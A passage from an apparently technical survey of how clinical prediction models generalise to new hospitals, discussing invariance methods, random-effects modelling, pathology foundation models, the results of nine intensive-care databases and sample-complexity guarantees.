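Defenders of invariance can reply that these collections contain the wrong kind of shift, a point Arjovsky and colleagues anticipated in 2019. When people label photographs by looking at them, the image determines the label, and annotators elsewhere would mostly give the same one. Because the relation between image and label is stable, pooled training has a good chance of success. Their counterexample is an X-ray whose label comes from a biopsy. That label does not come from the image, and the relation between the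 two may change from place to place. A benchmark without reversed correlations cannot test whether a method would still work if a correlation reversed.

The kind of shift affects how far pooled training falls behind. *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* compares methods for outlining organs and other structures in medical scans, scored from 0 to 100 by how well the predicted and true outlines overlap. When the timing of the contrast dye changed, pooled training scored 25.3, while a method that randomly altered the appearance of the training images scored 50.3. When only the site of prostate scans changed, the two methods scored 83.0 and 84.1, respectively. The better method used data augmentation, so these results don't show that invariance penalties work.

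The defenders' reply also has a drawback, because a team that chooses the sign over the mark accepts an average error of 0.20 instead of 0.10 at hospitals from $P$. To justify this, the team needs some reason to expect reversals, which the benchmarks don't provide. However, Londschien and colleagues found that anchor methods helped most at the intensive-care databases least like the training data.

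### When hospitals label patients differently

All of these methods assume that some relation between features and label is the same everywhere. Slavutsky and Blei (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling*, consider hospitals that use different diagnostic criteria. The label would then depend on the hospital even if every biological cause were known, so in general no representation of the record can have an invariant relation to the label.

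They propose to estimate the difference between hospitals and then average over it. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, one version of their model is

$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid x, e) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(\beta^\top f(x) + u_e))}, \qquad u_e \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

A neural network $f$ summarises the record, and the random intercept $u_e$ describes how readily hospital $e$ assigns the diagnosis. Training estimates $f$, $\beta$ and $\sigma$ together, averaging over the possible values of each hospital's intercept.

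This describes some coding habits well, because it makes hospitals disagree mainly about borderline patients. If a patient's score $\beta^\top f(x)$ is 0, a hospital with $u_e = 1$ assigns the diagnosis with probability 73% and one with $u_e = -1$ with probability 27%. For a clear case with a score of 4, the probabilities are 99% and 95%.

A new hospital's intercept is unknown without labels from it, so the model averages over the estimated normal distribution of intercepts. With $\sigma = 1.5$, a patient with a score of 2 gets a probability of 81%, compared with 88% at a hospital with an average intercept. Averaging makes the model less confident but never changes its yes-or-no prediction, which depends only on whether the score is positive. Any reduction in the error rate must therefore come from learning a better $f$.

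The method targets the average goal, using a loss instead of the error rate. Slavutsky and Blei measure this loss relative to a predictor that knows each hospital's own relation, and split it into the model's own error and a part that no predictor can remove without local information. The second part is the information that the hospital adds about the label once the record is known, which is the same quantity as in the lower bound by Dong and colleagues. Slavutsky and Blei show that if an invariant representation exists and the model can represent the true relation, the most economical representation with the lowest average loss is also invariant. If the record reveals the causal features only imperfectly, forcing invariance may discard useful information.

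In simulations where the hospital's effect was a simple shift in the outcome, the method came close to the lowest possible loss, while invariant risk minimisation did much worse as the effect grew. When the effect depended on the patient's features, the method still did best, but was further from the lowest possible loss. In four tasks of predicting whether molecules are active in laboratory tests, with groups of similar molecules as domains, its accuracy was 77% to 91%, compared with 65% to 81% for pooled training and 65% to 86% for invariant risk minimisation.

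The molecule results need some caution because, on two tasks, accuracy was the same to three decimal places in every repetition, which would happen if the model gave every molecule the same label. One of these accuracies was 86.6%. If that were the share of the more common label, assigning that label a probability of 86.6% for every molecule would give the same accuracy and a logarithmic loss of 0.39, slightly better than the method's 0.43. The method also did best on tumour images from hospitals it had not seen.

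A random intercept does not describe the scanner mark, whose relation to the diagnosis changes in strength and direction. Slavutsky and Blei leave richer random effects to future work. A model could, for example, treat the mark's reliability as random, but the reliabilities estimated from the training hospitals would still centre on 90%. A model that averages over these estimates would still rely on the mark, so its error at the outside hospital would again be 0.90. In Slavutsky and Blei's test with coloured digits, the random-intercept model came closest to the best possible accuracy even where the colour's effect reversed. But the effect had its original direction in all training domains, so the average-loss guarantee does not explain that success.

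## Do real hospitals behave like draws from one meta-distribution?

The assumption of a single meta-distribution has three parts: the training hospitals are selected at random, the selection of one does not influence the selection of another, and the distribution stays the same until the model is in use. Any of these can fail without the others. Hospitals can differ widely under the assumption, so a drop in accuracy at a new hospital is not enough to refute it. Better evidence comes from how hospitals got into the data, what they share, and how they change.

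### How hospitals enter a study

Studies that describe how they chose hospitals usually chose them by size or availability. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) modelled death within 30 days of a heart valve procedure, using the five hospitals with the most patients in its dataset. *Dual Model Deep Learning for Alzheimer Prognostication* (2025) kept only research centres with at least 20 participants. Eight centres remained, and one supplied 794 of the 1,945 participants.

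Researchers also pick their test hospitals by hand. *Trajectory-guided discharge stratification for heart failure* (2025) trained on four of six regional hospitals and tested on the other two, one small and one medium-sized. *Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models* (Zhang, Do and Lee, 2026) tested models of length of stay in intensive care on the hospitals with the most atypical average stays. This was intended as a stress test and is a good one, but the error at such hospitals probably overstates the average error under $P$.

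Choosing the largest hospitals can have the opposite effect. In the earlier example of 90 small hospitals and 10 large ones, a team that studied only the five largest would measure an error of 0.10 at each, while the true average over all 100 hospitals is 0.28.

Public databases add another filter, because a hospital appears in them only if it has the staff and the will to publish its records. A village clinic therefore had practically no chance of being among the nine intensive-care databases that Londschien and colleagues combined. Eight of the nine are on PhysioNet, a public repository. All nine come from the United States, Europe or China, and the sources include university hospitals in Amsterdam and Zhejiang.

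### What hospitals share

Hospitals that share suppliers can still be independent draws. If a lottery selects the hospitals, a scanner that half of them own is just a common feature of $P$. Dependence arises when hospitals enter the dataset together, for example because one vendor or hospital chain delivered all their records.

Suppose a team recruits 100 hospitals through five vendors of record systems, 20 from each, and differences between vendors account for 30% of the variance in error between hospitals. If the model will also be used with other vendors' systems, the average error over these hospitals is only as precise as an average over

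$$\frac{100}{1 + 19 \times 0.3} \approx 15$$

independent hospitals. Recruiting more hospitals through the same five vendors could never raise this number above 17.

Pathology provides a clear example of the effect of shared equipment. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) applied Phikon-v2, a foundation model that turns a tissue image into a list of numbers for other models to use, to lymph-node images from the five Dutch centres in the Camelyon dataset. Images from the three centres that used the same type of scanner formed a single cluster, while the other two centres, which each had their own scanner, formed separate clusters. In this model's output, the dataset looks more like three hospitals than five.

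Whether this clustering is a problem depends on the new hospital. If it uses one of the three scanners, the training data already cover its equipment, much as in the earlier example of hospitals that fall into six groups. If it uses a different scanner, data from the three centres that share a scanner may be little more useful than data from one of them.

The same hospital can also appear in two databases. MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, two of the nine intensive-care databases, both come from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Training a model on one and testing it on the other therefore measures how well it performs at the same hospital in a different period.

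### How hospitals change after the draw

The Boston hospital replaced its critical care information system in 2008. The version of MIMIC-III that Londschien and colleagues used ends that year, and MIMIC-IV begins that year. Severe kidney injury followed within 48 hours of 5.0% of the prediction times in MIMIC-III and 8.1% in MIMIC-IV. Changes over time may explain this difference, but so may the newborns included in the older database. The rates for circulatory failure were almost the same, at 13.4% and 13.2%.

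Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchy-Grounded Domains with Adaptive Granularity for Clinical Domain Generalization*, measured how time affects accuracy within MIMIC-IV. They trained models on earlier patients and tested them on patients admitted after 2017. They used the AUC to measure how well the models distinguished patients with the outcome from those without it.

| Training | AUC, death | AUC, readmission |
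|---|---|---|
| Standard, on earlier patients | 0.591 | 0.606 |
| UdonCare, on earlier patients | 0.667 | 0.673 |
| Standard, on patients from the later period | 0.689 | 0.685 |

The gap of 0.098 for death overstates the effect of drift. UdonCare, the method that Hu and colleagues propose, recovered 0.076 of it using the same earlier patients. Most of the gap therefore came from how the standard model used the old data, not from information that only later patients could provide.

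In other data, cancer progression was no harder to predict for later patients than for patients elsewhere. The model *Saga* (2026) predicted progression within a year with an AUC of 0.871 in a later period and 0.856 in another region.

A team could allow for some drift by treating each hospital in each year as a separate domain. This works if hospitals change at different times and in unrelated ways. It fails if a new coding rule takes effect everywhere at once, because no earlier hospital-year is a draw from the distribution that applies afterwards. The model can also cause a shared change. If its alarms lead staff to treat sepsis earlier, fewer of the patients it flags will die, and the relation it learned will weaken wherever hospitals use it.

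### How much performance varies between hospitals

Epic, which sells electronic record systems, also supplied hospitals with a model that warns of sepsis. In 2021 Wong and co-authors tested it at the University of Michigan's hospital and found that it separated patients with and without sepsis much less well than the company had reported. People now often cite the study to argue for testing a model locally before relying on it. But the study covered only one hospital system, so it could not show how much the model's performance varied across the hospitals that used it.

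Studies that leave out each centre in turn do provide such information. *Saga* had an average AUC of 0.849 across left-out centres, with a standard deviation of 0.021 between centres. The Alzheimer's study tested two predictions in this way at its eight centres. The first ranked patients by how soon their disease would progress, and was scored with the C-index, the share of comparable patient pairs that the model puts in the right order. The second was the starting level of each patient's cognitive trajectory, scored by $R^2$, the share of variance the model explains.

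| Prediction | Mean over centres | Standard deviation | Lowest centre | Highest centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of progression (C-index) | 0.938 | 0.023 | 0.904 | 0.968 |
| Starting level ($R^2$) | 0.317 | 0.190 | 0.034 | 0.620 |

The centres were the same in both rows, but one prediction transferred well everywhere and the other was almost worthless at one centre. How different the hospitals are therefore depends on the outcome and on the measure of performance. The largest centre had the lowest C-index, perhaps because leaving it out also removed 41% of the participants from the study's data.

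Models that perform well on average can still disagree about individual patients. *Resolving Prognostic Heterogeneity Among Patients with Identical Illness Severity Scores in Sepsis* (2026) had models from two institutions, the Boston hospital and Emory, score the same patients hour by hour. The median correlation between the two models' scores was 0.54 for Boston's patients and 0.59 for Emory's. For about one patient in seven or eight, the correlation was negative, so one model's risk score tended to rise while the other's fell. Between models trained at the same institution, the median correlations were 0.92 and 0.90. These correlations do not show which model was right, or whether a third model could have served both places.

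Wide variation is compatible with a single meta-distribution, as a decomposition by Zhang and colleagues makes clear. They consider a linear model in which each hospital shifts the outcome by a random amount with variance $\tau_0^2$. (This $\tau_0$ has nothing to do with the error threshold $\tau$.) At a new hospital whose shift is unknown, the expected squared error is

$$\text{error in the estimated coefficients} + \tau_0^2 + \sigma^2,$$

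where $\sigma^2$ is the variation between patients that the model cannot explain. Training data can reduce only the first term. In simulations with $\tau_0 = 2$ and $\sigma = 1$, the other two terms add up to 5. With 200 patients from five hospitals the total error was 5.90, and with the same number of patients from 40 hospitals it was 5.21. Spreading the patients over more hospitals removed about three quarters of the avoidable error, but no number of training hospitals could bring the total below 5. Every hospital in the simulation was an independent draw from one distribution.

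### Hospital signatures in pathology

In 2018 Zech and co-authors found that a neural network for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays often did worse on images from other hospital systems. A network could also identify which hospital system an image came from. If pneumonia is more common in one system than in another, a network can use the hospital system as a shortcut to predict pneumonia, but this shortcut fails at a new hospital.

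Pathology foundation models have the same problem. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten and found that all of them strongly represented the medical centre an image came from. Images clustered more by centre than by tissue or cancer type. According to a summary in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a simple classifier could identify the centre with 93–99% accuracy for all but one of the ten models. The cancer classifiers' errors were traceable to misleading similarities between images from the same centre. The summary also covers a later study of 20 models by Kömen and colleagues, in which performance still dropped between centres after both the stain colours and the models' output were corrected.

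Newer training methods can weaken these signatures. Filiot and colleagues, most of whom work at the company Waiv, fine-tuned ten foundation models to ignore differences in scanner and stain. This raised the models' average robustness index from 0.72 to 0.87. The index is higher when an image's nearest neighbours share its biology and lower when they share its hospital.

Phikon-v2 changed the most. Before fine-tuning, an automatic grouping of its Camelyon images had an agreement score of 0.46 with the five centres and 0.00 with the presence of cancer (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). After fine-tuning, agreement with the centres fell to 0.01 and agreement with the presence of cancer rose to 0.67. None of the five centres had supplied images for the fine-tuning. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) also reports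 a higher index for every fine-tuned model, with values approaching 0.9. On one of its datasets, though, images of the same class became slightly less likely to be neighbours.

A signature is consistent with a single meta-distribution, since each draw from $P$ may have its own scanner and stain. Removing it should reduce the variation in error between hospitals, which makes every guarantee about new hospitals easier to obtain. But the index does not measure a classifier's error at a new hospital, only which images lie close together.

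### Nine intensive-care databases

The study by Londschien and colleagues is the largest test of an invariance method on hospital data, with about 400,000 patients.

| Database | Hospitals | Years | Stays | Circulatory failure within 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU | 207 in the United States | 2015–2016 | 188,257 | 17.8% |
| MIMIC-III (part) | 1 in Boston | 2001–2008 | 34,154 | 13.4% |
| MIMIC-IV | the same one in Boston | 2008–2022 | 93,679 | 13.2% |
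| HiRID | 1 in Switzerland | 2008–2016 | 33,586 | 5.2% |
| AUMCdb | 1 in Amsterdam | 2003–2016 | 22,897 | 9.3% |
| SICdb | 1 in Salzburg | 2013–2021 | 27,115 | 3.9% |
| NWICU | 12 around Chicago | 2020–2022 | 28,150 | 15.1% |
| PICdb | 1 children's hospital in China | 2010–2018 | 13,516 | 1.2% |
| Zigong | 1 in China, infections only | 2019–2020 | 2,583 | 4.6% |

The four tasks were to predict circulatory failure within 8 hours, severe kidney injury within 48 hours, lactate level in 4 hours, and creatinine level in 24 hours. Londschien and colleagues called the first six databases in the table the core, and tested on each of them with models trained on the other five. They judged the last three "truly out-of-distribution" beforehand because of their patients or sparse measurements, and tested on them with models trained on all six core databases.

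Some of the differences in the last column come from different definitions. Blood pressure was so rarely available in PICdb and Zigong that the researchers had to define the absence of circulatory failure differently there. This is a real example of similar patients getting different labels at different hospitals.

Londschien and colleagues applied anchor regression, which penalises uneven mean residuals, to linear models and developed a version for boosted decision trees, which add up the predictions of many small trees. For creatinine, the tree version reduced the squared error by about 1% on eICU, HiRID, MIMIC-III and NWICU, and by about 3% on PICdb. The linear version reduced it by 1–3% on SICdb, Zigong and PICdb. For the other tasks, there were gains on some databases and none on others.

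Because a gain of 1% sounds negligible, the researchers estimated how many patients from the target database a purely local model would need to match the external one. On MIMIC-III, the best anchor setting for trees roughly doubled that number, as did the best linear setting on eICU, SICdb and Zigong. These gains assume a penalty strength that suits the target, but a team has to choose the strength without seeing the target. The usual method, leaving out one training database at a time, gave values between 1 and 4, which Londschien and colleagues consider reasonable for the core databases but too weak for the other three.

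That failure bears on the assumption, because if all nine databases were draws from one distribution, the differences among the core databases would be a fair guide to the differences at a new one. PICdb is the obvious exception. Its typical creatinine level is 35–48% below that of every other database, because its patients are children, who have less muscle. It was also the most dissimilar target for both kinds of model. This ranking is weak statistical evidence, since the most extreme of nine random draws has a one-in-three chance of being one of three named in advance. The medical reason is much stronger evidence. Salzburg's database, however, was in the core and was about as dissimilar as NWICU, so expert judgement did not identify every unusual hospital.

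The results also fit the theory of anchor regression only loosely. The theory assumes that, apart from the shift, prediction is equally hard everywhere, but the error differed between databases by far more than the penalty changed it. The penalty also still helped when the researchers replaced the database labels with diagnosis codes. Staff assign these codes at the end of a stay, which breaks one of the theory's conditions. The method may therefore work partly for reasons that its guarantee does not cover.

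### When local patients replace other hospitals' data

Londschien and colleagues then used labelled patients from the target hospital, starting with 25 and adding more. They compared the external model, a model trained only on the local patients, and an external model adjusted to the local patients. To adjust a linear model, they penalised differences between its coefficients and those of the external model. For trees, they kept each tree's splits and updated only the values at its leaves.

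The best model depended on the number of local patients. With very few, the unchanged external model was best because the local data were too noisy to improve it. With more, the adjusted model was best. With a great many, the local model was best and the external data no longer helped.

For five of the six core databases, the external data helped as much as data from about 1,500 to 15,000 local patients, depending on the task. They stopped being useful once a hospital had roughly 10,000 to 50,000 patients of its own. For creatinine and lactate at the children's hospital, the external data helped only as much as data from about 100 local patients. A paediatric unit could soon collect that much data itself, so the adult data would help it only temporarily.

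This also gives a practical measure of how far a hospital lies from the others. If a model trained elsewhere performs as well as one trained on 5,000 local patients, it has learned something that applies at the new hospital. If it only matches one trained on 100, the training hospitals are a poor guide to this one, even if the model's error looks acceptable. The measure requires local labels, which are scarcest at the hospitals that most need the external model.

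### Methods compared at hospitals they had not seen

Hu and colleagues also tested UdonCare on eICU. The method uses groups of diseases as its domains, rather than hospitals. It groups patients by diagnosis, using the official hierarchy of disease codes, and then removes information that identifies the group from the model's internal representation. The team trained on hospitals in the Northeast, West and South of the United States and tested on those in the Midwest, but did not state how many Midwestern hospitals were included.

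| Training method | AUC, readmission | Weighted F1, next diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.513 | 53.9 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 0.583 | 59.2 |
| ManyDG (each patient as a domain) | 0.602 | 60.6 |
| UdonCare | 0.621 | 61.8 |
| Standard, trained on Midwest patients | 0.693 | 63.2 |

F1 combines the share of predicted diagnoses that are correct with the share of actual diagnoses that the model finds. On this task UdonCare closed most of the gap to the model with local data. The readmission result is harder to interpret because standard training on three other regions did barely better than chance in the Midwest, which is odd. Such a weak baseline may exaggerate how much the other methods add.

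*Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift* (Zhang and Li, 2026) trained a model on records from three hospital systems and tested it on a fourth. While the model learned to predict outcomes, a second network learned to identify the hospital from the model's internal representation. Training rewarded the model when the second network failed, and also included an invariance penalty. The full method reached an AUC of 0.842 at the test hospital, compared with 0.819 for standard training, 0.831 without the second network and 0.834 without the invariance penalty. Accuracy in identifying the hospital fell from 72% to 40%. But the study gives no confidence intervals, and it reports only one AUC per method although it had three prediction tasks.

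Pizzochero and Ratti (2026) make a simpler comparison in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, an essay on the philosophy of prediction. They trained a network to detect cancer in lymph-node images from Radboud University Medical Center and tested it on images from Canisius Wilhelmina Hospital. The AUC was 0.98 on new slides from Radboud and 0.94 on slides from Canisius. They conclude that the network generalises well. However, both hospitals are among the three Camelyon centres with the same type of scanner, so the images differed in slide preparation and staining but not in scanner type.

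| Study | Training data | Hospitals held out | AUC there, standard training | AUC there, best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Three US regions | One region, number not stated | 0.513 | 0.621 |
| Zhang and Li | Three hospital systems | One system | 0.819 | 0.842 |
| Pizzochero and Ratti | One hospital | One | 0.94 | Not compared |

The amount of training data can matter as much as the method. On the prostate scans from *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization*, standard training came within two points of the paper's method at unfamiliar sites. With only five training patients, standard training scored 27.8 and the paper's method scored 64.2.

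### Why one test hospital is not enough

The version of Camelyon17 in the WILDS benchmark collection contains images from five hospitals and reserves one for the final test. A result at that hospital is a single draw from $P$. An error of 0.10 there could mean that every hospital has an error near 0.10, or that errors range from 0.02 to 0.40 and this hospital's happened to be low. The sample variance divides by the number of hospitals minus one, so it is undefined for a single hospital.

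A large number of images can conceal this. Pizzochero and Ratti tested on 34,904 patches. If these were independent and the network misclassified 10% of them, the standard error would be 0.0016. But all the patches came from ten slides at one hospital, so this figure is far too small even for that hospital, and it doesn't measure uncertainty about any other. Retraining with different random seeds doesn't help, since every run uses the same test hospital. The standard deviations in Hu and colleagues' tables have the same limitation.

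Two test hospitals are enough to estimate the standard deviation between hospitals, but the estimate is almost useless. If errors are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.45 to 32 times the estimate. With the eight Alzheimer's centres it runs from about 0.7 to 2.0 times the estimate, so the C-index's true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.015 to 0.047. Testing on each of the five Camelyon hospitals in turn would help less than five hospitals normally would, given their scanners.

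The same problem affects comparisons between methods. Zhang and Li's improvement of 0.023 is a single observation, and the gain may well differ between hospitals, as the gain from anchor regression did across the intensive-care databases. A method that outperforms another on a benchmark with one test hospital could do worse than it at most other hospitals.

Few multi-hospital studies account for the grouping of patients by hospital, even when they have enough hospitals to do so. Zhang and colleagues cite a review of 50 multicentre studies of cardiovascular risk models, 39 of which ignored the grouping in their analysis.

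### Checking the assumption in a hospital network

A network that wants to rely on the theorems for random draws can look for the following.

| Part of the assumption | Counts for it | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | A lottery chose the training hospitals from a list of all future users, and few declined | Hospitals volunteered, or the team took the largest |
| Independence | Hospitals entered the data one by one, whoever supplies their equipment | One vendor or chain brought in many hospitals, and errors cluster by vendor or chain |
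| Stability | The error of an unchanged model stays level at the same hospitals from year to year | The error rises at many hospitals at once |

If the hospitals were not chosen by lottery, a team can still compare those that took part with those that did not, because it usually knows every hospital's size, equipment and mix of patients, even without labelled records. If the two groups differ clearly in a way that affects the model's errors, the training hospitals cannot be treated as a random sample of the network.

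New hospitals provide a further test. If 17 training hospitals and three new ones are independent draws from the same distribution, every set of three hospitals out of the 20 is equally likely to be the new ones. The probability that the model flags a larger share of patients as high-risk at all three new hospitals than at any of the 17 is then at most 1 in 1,140, so observing this would be strong evidence against a common distribution. The test needs no labels, but the team must decide in advance which quantity to compare, because among hundreds of laboratory values some will look extreme by chance.

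The same comparison has little power with only one new hospital. Under the assumption, that hospital has a 1 in 18 chance of having the highest share among the 18 hospitals, so even the most extreme result would not be very surprising. An unremarkable result is even weaker evidence for the assumption, because unlabelled records cannot rule out that the new hospital codes differently.

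## What can be promised when the new hospital is not a draw from the same meta-distribution?

Suppose a model fails at most at a share $\gamma$ of the hospitals in $P$, and a health ministry uses it at hospitals drawn from a different distribution $Q$. If no type of hospital is more than $B$ times as common under $Q$ as under $P$, the model fails at most at a share $B\gamma$ of the hospitals in $Q$. This is because the hospitals where the model fails have probability at most $\gamma$ under $P$, and their probability under $Q$ is at most $B$ times as large.

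For example, suppose rural hospitals make up 5% of $P$ and all of $Q$, in the same proportions relative to each other. Then $B = 1/0.05 = 20$. With $\gamma = 0.05$ the limit is 100%, so there is no guarantee, because the bad hospitals could be exactly the rural ones. With $\gamma = 0.005$ at most 10% of the rural hospitals are bad.

By the count for 1,000 models and $\delta = 0.05$, this smaller $\gamma$ takes 1,981 training hospitals instead of the 100 needed for $\gamma = 0.1$. About 99 of the 1,981 would be rural, and a random sample of 100 rural hospitals would give the same guarantee for rural hospitals, so the urban ones add nothing to it. Testing a finished model similarly takes 598 fresh hospitals from $P$ or 29 rural ones. For infinite classes, the bound that Dwork and colleagues proved in 2025 shrinks slightly more slowly than $1/n$, so dividing $\gamma$ by 20 takes somewhat more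 than 20 times as many hospitals.

The factor $B$ has to hold for every group of hospitals, however small. Suppose 1% of the rural hospitals in $P$ have no laboratory of their own, compared with 20% of those in $Q$. For this group the factor is $0.2/(0.05 \times 0.01) = 400$. We get a better bound by assuming that the model fails at all of these hospitals and applying the factor only to the rest, where it is about 16. With $\gamma = 0.005$, this gives $0.20 + 16 \times 0.005 = 0.28$, so at most 28% of the hospitals in $Q$ are bad. The same method works for hospitals that never occur in $P$, for which no finite $B$ exists. A ministry can calculate $B$ for anything in its register, such as size or location, but not for coding habits that nobody has recorded.

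### A promise relative to the training hospitals

In *Rural Readiness*, where an adversary chooses the $n$ training hospitals and the new one, no absolute promise of low error is possible. Dwork and colleagues therefore compare the model with others that the training hospitals could not have ruled out. For a hypothesis class $H$ and a threshold $\beta$, these form the benchmark set

$$H_\beta = \{h \in H : \mathrm{err}_{D_i}(h) \le \beta \ \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, n\}.$$

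The learner must return a model $\hat h$ which, with probability at least $1-\delta$, satisfies

$$\mathrm{err}_{D'}(\hat h) \le \max_{h \in H_\beta} \mathrm{err}_{D'}(h) + \varepsilon \quad \text{for every possible hospital } D'.$$

The model's error at the new hospital exceeds that of the worst model in the benchmark set by at most a small $\varepsilon$. This guarantee assumes only that some model in the class, the universal predictor, has an error of at most $\tau^\star < \beta$ at every training hospital. The universal predictor may fail at the new hospital.

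No model can always match the best member, so the comparison is with the worst. In the sign-and-mark example from the section on invariance, the mark is better at hospitals from $P$, but the sign is better at the outside hospital.

Any member of the benchmark set satisfies the guarantee, so the learner only has to find one. By the earlier argument about measurement error, min-max training finds one if every measured error is within $(\beta - \tau^\star)/2$ of the true error.

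### When the promise is informative

How strong the promise is depends on which models remain in the benchmark set. Suppose the class contains only the sign and the mark, and $\beta = 0.25$. At training hospitals drawn from $P$, the sign has an error of 0.20 and the mark's error is never above 0.15, so both pass however many of these hospitals we sample. The worse of them has an error of 0.90 at the outside hospital, which makes the promise almost empty. If we add one training hospital where the mark agrees with the diagnosis for only 70% of patients, its error there is 0.30, which removes it from the benchmark set. Only the sign remains, and the promised error at the outside hospital falls to $0.20 + \varepsilon$.

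A lower $\beta$ also makes the benchmark set smaller and the promise stronger, but the learner then needs data from more patients to tell which models pass.

Unlabelled records from the new hospital can show that the promise is weak. If two benchmark models disagree on a share $q$ of its patients, the worse one has an error of at least $q/2$, by the same count as in the two-world argument. The sign and the mark disagree on 26% of patients at a typical hospital from $P$ and on 74% at the outside hospital, so the promised error there is at least 0.37. Agreement proves much less, because all benchmark models may make the same mistakes if the new hospital codes a disease differently.

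### What the promise costs in labelled patients

In the worst case over hypothesis classes of VC dimension $v$, the total number of labelled patients needed is, up to logarithmic factors,

$$\frac{\beta}{(\beta - \tau^\star)^2}\; n\,\big(v + \log(1/\delta)\big).$$

This holds when $v$ is at least about $10 \ln n$. If $\tau^\star = 0.2$, the fraction in front is 100 for $\beta = 0.25$ and 30 for $\beta = 0.3$.

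The relaxed benchmark set also contains models that exceed $\beta$ at up to a share $\gamma_0$ of the training hospitals. For $\gamma_0$ between $1/n$ and $1/4$, the number of labelled patients becomes

$$\frac{\beta}{(\beta - \tau^\star)^2}\; \frac{1}{\gamma_0}\,\big(v + \log(1/\delta)\big),$$

which doesn't depend on the number of hospitals. With 1,000 hospitals and $\gamma_0 = 0.05$, the relaxed version needs about a fiftieth as many patients as the strict one, ignoring constants and logarithms. The algorithm that compares models on small batches from random hospitals, described earlier for hospitals drawn from $P$, works here too.

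Dwork and colleagues give a second algorithm. Let $r$ be the smallest number of failures that excludes a model from the relaxed set. For every group of $r$ training hospitals, the algorithm measures each model's average error over the group and rejects the model if that average is above $(\tau^\star + \beta)/2$. A model with $r$ or more failures has an average error above $\beta$ on some such group, while the universal predictor stays at or below $\tau^\star$ on all of them. In the strict version, $r = 1$, so the algorithm tests each hospital separately.

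### One good test among many

Dwork and colleagues show that the factor $n$ is unavoidable by constructing a problem in which the learner must find one good test. Each patient's record has $nM + 1$ yes-or-no test results, and the hypothesis class has one model per test, which uses that test's result as the diagnosis. The good test has error $\tau^\star$ at every training hospital. The other tests form $n$ blocks of $M$. Tests in block $i$ have error slightly above $\beta$ at hospital $i$ and $\tau^\star$ everywhere else. The strict benchmark set therefore contains only the good test, and only data from hospital $i$ can show that the tests in block $i$ are worse.

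At the new hospital, all test results are independent coin tosses, and the label equals the result of the good test. Any two tests disagree on half of the patients there. A model with an error below $1/4$ is therefore closer to the good test than to any other, so anyone with such a model can identify the good test.

At each training hospital, the learner needs on the order of $\beta \log M/(\beta - \tau^\star)^2$ patients to distinguish the good test from the $M$ tests in that hospital's block. Patients from other hospitals don't help, because the good test and the tests in that block have the same error at those hospitals. Summing over hospitals gives the factor $n$, and since $M$ can be about $2^v/n$, $\log M$ grows in proportion to $v$. The bound holds even if the learner decides after each patient which hospital to sample next, and even if the model has to work only at this one new hospital.

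The construction also shows why low error at every training hospital is not enough. Suppose $\beta = 0.25$ and there are ten hospitals and blocks of 100, which gives 1,001 tests. The tests err independently, so a majority vote of all 1,001 is almost never wrong at the training hospitals, but it is wrong for 49% of patients at the new one. Finding some model with low error at $n$ known hospitals takes far fewer patients, on the order of $n + v$ instead of $nv$, but that model may be a vote like this one. Dwork and colleagues recover the $n + v$ rate when $\beta > 2\tau^\star$ and the hypothesis class contains every majority vote of its own members. The benchmark set then also contains such votes, which weakens the guarantee.

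The relaxed version needs less data in this example because its guarantee is weaker. Each bad test fails at only one training hospital, so if $\gamma_0 \ge 1/n$, every test belongs to the relaxed set. The learner can return any of them without looking at any patient data, but the guaranteed error at the new hospital is then $1/2$. The example of the sign and the mark has the same problem. If only one of 100 training hospitals shows that the mark can fail, a team that ignores 1% of its hospitals may ignore that one. The relaxed version makes sense if the team suspects that a few hospitals have faulty data, but not if the hospitals it ignores are its only evidence of how different a hospital can be.

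### Do labelled patients from the new hospital help?

A remote clinic might be able to label a few dozen of its own patients. Dwork and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, this does not reduce the order of the number of patients needed from the training hospitals. The lower bound remains until the number of labelled local patients reaches the order of

$$\frac{v + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

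and with that many the clinic could train a model on its own patients alone. For $v = 100$, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this is about 41,000 patients if the unspecified constant is 1. If the benchmark models make no mistakes at the new hospital, the denominator is $\varepsilon$ instead of $\varepsilon^2$, which gives about 2,100.

The proof again uses the good test, but adds noise to the labels at the new hospital. For small $\varepsilon$, the good test is right for a fraction $1/2 + 4\varepsilon$ of patients there, and every other test is right for half. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, these fractions are 54% and 50%, so each local patient provides very little information about which test is good. A small local sample leaves too many candidates, and the training hospitals still have to rule out nearly all of them.

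This worst-case result concerns reducing the number of patients needed elsewhere, and local labels can still be useful. In the intensive-care databases, adjusting an external model to local patients often helped well before a purely local model was competitive. Local labels can also improve the guarantee by letting a team choose among models that the training hospitals' data could not separate. If only the sign and the mark remain, 20 labelled patients at the outside hospital will usually be enough to choose between them, since the sign should make about 4 mistakes and the mark about 18. With 1,000 remaining models, about 2,120 local patients are enough to measure every model's error to within 0.05, whatever the new hospital is like.

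### Why unlabelled records are not enough

Unlabelled records are much easier to get, and a whole field, domain adaptation, studies how to use them. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, consider a learner with labelled patients from one source hospital and unlabelled patients from the new one. The learner should come close to the best model in its class at the new hospital. They examine three common assumptions:

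- Covariate shift: $D(y \mid x)$ is the same at both hospitals.
- Similar records: for any two models in the class, the share of patients on whom they disagree is nearly the same at both hospitals. Write $\Delta$ for the largest difference.
- A shared good model: some model in the class has low error at both hospitals. Write $\lambda$ for the lowest possible sum of its two errors.

Covariate shift together with either one of the others is not enough, for any algorithm and any number of patients.

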